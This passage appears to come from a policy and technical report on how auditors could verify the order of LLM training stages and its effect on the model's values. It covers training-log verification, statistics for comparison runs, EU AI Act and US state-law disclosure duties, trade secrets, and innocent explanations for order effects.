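An auditor would have to establish the order in which the developer trained the model, whether another order would have given a different balance among values, and whether the developer disclosed the choice and its real reason. Besides the model's weights, the auditor needs a verifiable training record, comparison models, and access to the company's documents and people, because forensic traces in the weights rarely reveal an unknown order and never reveal a motive.

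### Checking a training log

An auditor would need a training record it can test, because the log a developer hands over might be false. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes such a record, called a "training transcript". It contains the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints.

The most direct test is to retrain part of the run. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data the log lists next, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. Hardware noise prevents an exact match, so the auditor has to allow a small difference, based on how much repeated runs from the same checkpoint and data differ from each other.

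Retraining takes a lot of compute, so the auditor can check only a few segments. If the log is false for a share f of the segments, k random checks find at least one false segment with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. If a developer swapped two stages in the log that together make up half the run, ten checks would miss the swap about 1 time in 1,000. But if the developer hid extra data in 1 segment out of 100, ten checks would miss it about 90% of the time.

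A test that takes less computation relies on memorisation, the temporary drop in a model's loss on text it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues subtract the model's loss on each training example from its average loss on unseen text. In a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, the difference was largest, on average, at the checkpoint immediately after the training segment containing the example. The pattern disappeared when they compared the checkpoints with a random order instead of the true one, so the test is sensitive to order. It needs only about 1% of the training examples, and the new tests together use about 1.3% as much computing power as the original run, not counting any retraining.

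The pattern was clearer in larger models, up to the largest tested, at 1 billion parameters, but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. These were pretraining runs, so the test still needs to be tried on the preference-training stages that matter most for values.

A developer might also join the start of one run to the end of another to hide what the second model learned early on. The weights then change abruptly where the runs meet, and the later checkpoints show no sign of having memorized the data used before that point.

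Choi and colleagues also propose a defence against harmful reordering of examples, like the attacks by Shumailov and colleagues. The developer computes a hash of the dataset, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any of the data change, and uses it to generate the random order of the examples. The developer then can't choose an order that suits them, and the auditor can recompute the correct one.

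Generating the data order from a hash protects the order within a dataset but not the order of the training stages. A developer who trains on several datasets one after another generates a new random order for each, but still decides which dataset comes first. The developer also adds a random number it chooses to the hash so that it can run several experiments. It could therefore train several versions, keep the one whose values it preferred, and have a valid log for that version.

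Choi and colleagues say that their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the hash has to cover all the data before training begins.

### Making a log harder to forge

Later systems make the developer commit to its log as training proceeds. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger in which each entry records the step number, the documents in the batch, some test results and a fingerprint of the new weights. Each entry's hash also depends on the previous one, so moving a harmlessness batch from step 500 to step 100 would change every hash from step 100 onwards.

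A chain of hashes protects a log from later editing, but a developer could still write false entries from the start. The auditor therefore has to retrain some segments, and the developer must not know in advance which ones. Under *OVIG* (2026), the developer commits to its ordered checkpoints before the segments are chosen, so it can't alter them afterwards. This matters because, as *SciCheck* (2026) notes, researchers have forged logs that pass an earlier scheme's checks, using less computation than honest training.

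*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) comes closest to a complete record. Its system signs an entry for every update, including a compressed fingerprint of the weights, and replays a random sample of updates. On a 2-billion-parameter model, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The paper also explains that memorisation tests are insufficient alone, because a model can show the expected memory of all the declared data and still have trained on undeclared data.

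The practical version assumes that the developer can't tamper with a small, deliberately obscured program that signs the entries. Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust this program, but Liu and Sharma say these are usually too slow to be practical. Liu and Sharma also tested only models far smaller than the largest ones.

### How many comparison models?

A verified log shows what the developer did, but not what would have happened if the training stages had run in another order. To find out, the auditor can train small replicas in the original order and with two stages swapped, keeping the data, strengths and starting point the same. Each order needs several runs with different random seeds, because even identical recipes give slightly different models.

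The variation between seeds in OrthAlign's runs is unknown, but suppose the share of harmless answers has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points. A gap as large as the 4.6 points in harmlessness between OrthAlign's two orders would arise by chance about one time in ten. If helpfulness varied by the same amount, a gap as large as the 9.3 points between the two orders would arise about one time in a thousand.

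An auditor needs roughly 16 × (standard deviation ÷ true gap)² runs per order to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the formula gives a small number, the auditor needs slightly more runs than that.

| True gap between orders | Runs needed per order |
|---|---|
| 4 points | 6 |
| 2 points | 17 |
| 1 point | 64 |

Asking each model more questions makes its score more precise, but it doesn't reduce the variation between seeds. Only more runs help with that.

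The auditor also has to limit the number of comparisons. Testing all 3,307 values in the list that Zhang and colleagues used would produce about 165 false alarms at the 5% level, even if order had no effect. An auditor with no particular suspicion could use half the runs to look for shifted values and the other half to confirm them. Swapping only neighbouring stages makes a seven-stage pipeline more manageable, since there are six such pairs.

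After the first tests, the auditor should fine-tune all the replicas on the same ordinary data and test them again, because some differences appear only after more training.

### From small replicas to the full model

Compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by training tokens. A replica with a hundredth of the parameters and a hundredth of the data uses a ten-thousandth of the full run's compute, so 34 of them (17 per order) would use about 0.3%. With a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data, the same 34 would use 34%.

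Results from the smaller replicas may not carry over well to the full model. In Yu and colleagues' unlearning experiments, only the last position had a consistent effect across models, and in Baines and colleagues' tests, the effect of midtraining documents varied greatly between models. An auditor who finds an order effect in small replicas therefore has reason to question the developer, but finding none doesn't rule one out in the full model.

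A better test is to branch from one of the developer's own checkpoints, which avoids repeating pretraining. The auditor takes the full-size model from before the two stages in question, runs those stages in the opposite order, and completes the rest of the pipeline.

Branching still allows only a few runs. With two runs per order and a standard deviation of 2 points estimated from those four runs, the measured gap would have to exceed 8.6 points to pass the usual 5% test. If the auditor could take the same standard deviation from the small replicas instead, a gap of 3.9 points would be enough. The auditor would then have to justify assuming that seeds cause as much variation in large models as in small ones.

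### Testing the balance at each checkpoint

The tests should use cases where two values conflict, whichever models the auditor compares. Zhang and colleagues' collection is a natural source. In more than 70,000 of their cases, some of the twelve models favoured a value while others opposed it. These cases are the most promising for an audit because they leave models room to differ, whereas a request that every model refuses reveals little about a trade-off.

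An auditor would need to run only a few thousand of the 300,000 cases on each checkpoint, chosen before anyone sees the results and kept from the developer so that it can't train on them. Checkpoints from before SFT can't hold a normal conversation, so they need a simpler format, such as the two-choice questions that Tice and colleagues used.

An auditor who ran the same cases at each checkpoint could see when the balance changed, as stance tracking does for political views. If a model became much less candid about its maker's products during a stage described as mathematics training, the auditor would want to see that stage's data. Such a change wouldn't by itself show an order effect, because the stage might have caused the same change at any point in training.

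The auditor then needs a baseline for what the balance should be. Developers' published specifications are the obvious choice, but they leave many conflicts unresolved. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, all five OpenAI models broke OpenAI's specification 5 to 13 times more often in cases where the models disagreed strongly. Some of these cases exposed contradictions, such as between assuming good intentions and restricting risky information. The models seemed to take arbitrary positions between the two. A developer could steer how a model resolves such conflicts without breaking any published rule.

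Judging compliance is also difficult. Three AI judges assessed whether answers followed the specification, and their agreement score (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed mostly because they interpreted the rules differently. If the same judge scores both models, an auditor can therefore be more confident that one training order produced a more cautious model than that either model broke the specification.

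### What the EU requires developers to document

The EU comes closest to requiring disclosure of training order. The AI Act's *Annex XI* requires providers of general-purpose models to document the training process, the key design choices and their rationale, and what the model is designed to optimise for. Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning, where applicable.

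Providers can use the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply. In its *Model Documentation Form*, they describe the "main steps or stages" of training in a recommended 400 words, and explain how and why they made their key design choices in another 200. The example answer describes pretraining and then training on human preferences, so an honest answer would normally reveal the order of the main stages.

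The form wouldn't reveal much more. A 400-word description of a seven-stage pipeline leaves under 60 words per stage. The form has no questions about which other orders the provider tried, how they affected the model's values, or how the provider ordered the data within a stage. The provider also has to explain its choice of order only if that counts as a key design choice, and the provider is the first to judge whether it does.

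The code also requires providers of models with systemic risk to give the EU's AI Office a report specifying how they intend the model to prioritise different principles and instructions. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) argues that this covers only conflicts that could significantly affect systemic risk, such as honesty against withholding dangerous information. OpenAI's specification alone has more than 30 principles, so documenting every possible conflict would be a heavy burden. On Chan's reading, an auditor would get a baseline for the most dangerous conflicts but not for others, such as fairness against profit.

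The code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed. Signatories must keep old versions of their documentation for 10 years after a model's release, which would help an auditor investigating the model later. But authorities see the form only if they request it, and the code encourages but does not require providers to publish any of it.

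On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained enforcement powers to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office could ask about training order in such a request if it had a reason to, since the code also commits signatories to supply additional information that the Office needs for its tasks.

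### The three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate the largest developers through laws that concern catastrophic risks and don't require a general account of training. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares the three. In Illinois and California, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's threshold is 100 people. The harm must also have one of a few listed causes, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

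| Law | Status in December 2026 | Closest requirement to training order |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; enforceable against model providers since August 2026 | Describe the training process and justify key design choices |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework |
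| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Annual independent audit from 2028 |

The dates for California and New York come from a November 2026 report by The Paypers. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits. From January 1, 2028, an independent auditor must assess each large developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls. The developer must then publish a redacted copy of the report.

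The law firm WSGR says that developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish. But the auditor's job is to check whether the developer followed the law and its own risk framework. Training records might become relevant if, for example, the developer had promised in its framework to test for loss of control after every training stage. The audit would not cover an order of stages that made a model slightly more favourable to its developer's products.

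None of the four laws, as these sources describe them, explicitly requires a developer to disclose the order of its training, test other orders, or report how the order affected the model's values.

### Cost and capacity

Regulators could not fully audit every model. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the EU's new enforcement team has 38 staff. Regulators would have to rely on work by developers or paid auditors, and start with the checks that need the fewest resources.

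Keeping a log and testing a few thousand value conflicts per checkpoint would cost little compared with training. If the balance never moved far from the developer's stated priorities, the auditor would need only some random checks beyond that. Replicas and branches would be worth the expense when a large shift had no obvious cause in the data. This approach would miss steering that appears only after further training, unless the auditor also fine-tuned some of the checkpoints.

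### Trade secrets

An ordered log with checkpoints contains nearly everything a competitor would want. That is a strong objection to publishing the log but a much weaker one to showing it to an auditor. EU authorities already have to protect trade secrets in the documents they receive, and Illinois lets developers impose security and confidentiality rules on auditors.

Technical measures can help too. Choi and colleagues suggest giving the auditor only hashes of the data and weights, and supplying the originals on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement between countries, and concludes that partly re-running a training transcript in a mutually trusted data centre could verify practically every property of the run. Cryptographic proofs might eventually go further. According to the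 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the ZkAudit system has the developer commit to its data and weights, prove that training on the data produced the weights, and later answer an auditor's questions about both without revealing them.

### Innocent explanations

The hardest objection to treating an order effect as evidence of steering is that order effects are normal. Every developer has to choose some order, and many orders will shift the balance a little. As an invented example, suppose 10 of 1,000 training pipelines are covertly steered. If an audit detects a suspicious shift in 8 of those 10, and 30% of the other 990 have an equally large shift by accident, the audit flags 305 pipelines, of which only 8 were steered. A shift alone would be good evidence of intent only if steering were common or accidental shifts were rare.

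Better evidence would come from records, made at the time, of which orders the developer tried, which value tests it ran on each version, who saw the results before choosing, and what reason they gave. A developer that never measured the relevant value could hardly have chosen an order for its effect on that value. An auditor would have more reason to question a developer that tested six versions for friendliness towards its own products and then explained its choice only in terms of coding scores.

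The auditor can also test the developer's stated reason for the order. If a developer says it put preference training last to repair the model's writing, replicas trained in the other order should write worse. If they write equally well, the explanation looks weak, though the developer may have made an honest mistake. Developers could also record each change to the order with its date and reason. Requiring them to fix the order in advance would make later changes easier to spot, but it isn't realistic when they keep revising their recipes for good technical reasons, as NVIDIA did.

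Records can be incomplete, and an executive who wanted to hide a motive would avoid writing it down, so employees may be the only source. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool. The Illinois law protects staff who report violations of it and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But that protection might not extend to an employee who reported covert steering, because no Illinois rule covers the order of training.

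A rule that didn't depend on intent could avoid much of this difficulty. If developers had to report any large effect they knew training order had on the balance among values, an auditor would only have to show that a developer measured such an effect and did not report it.
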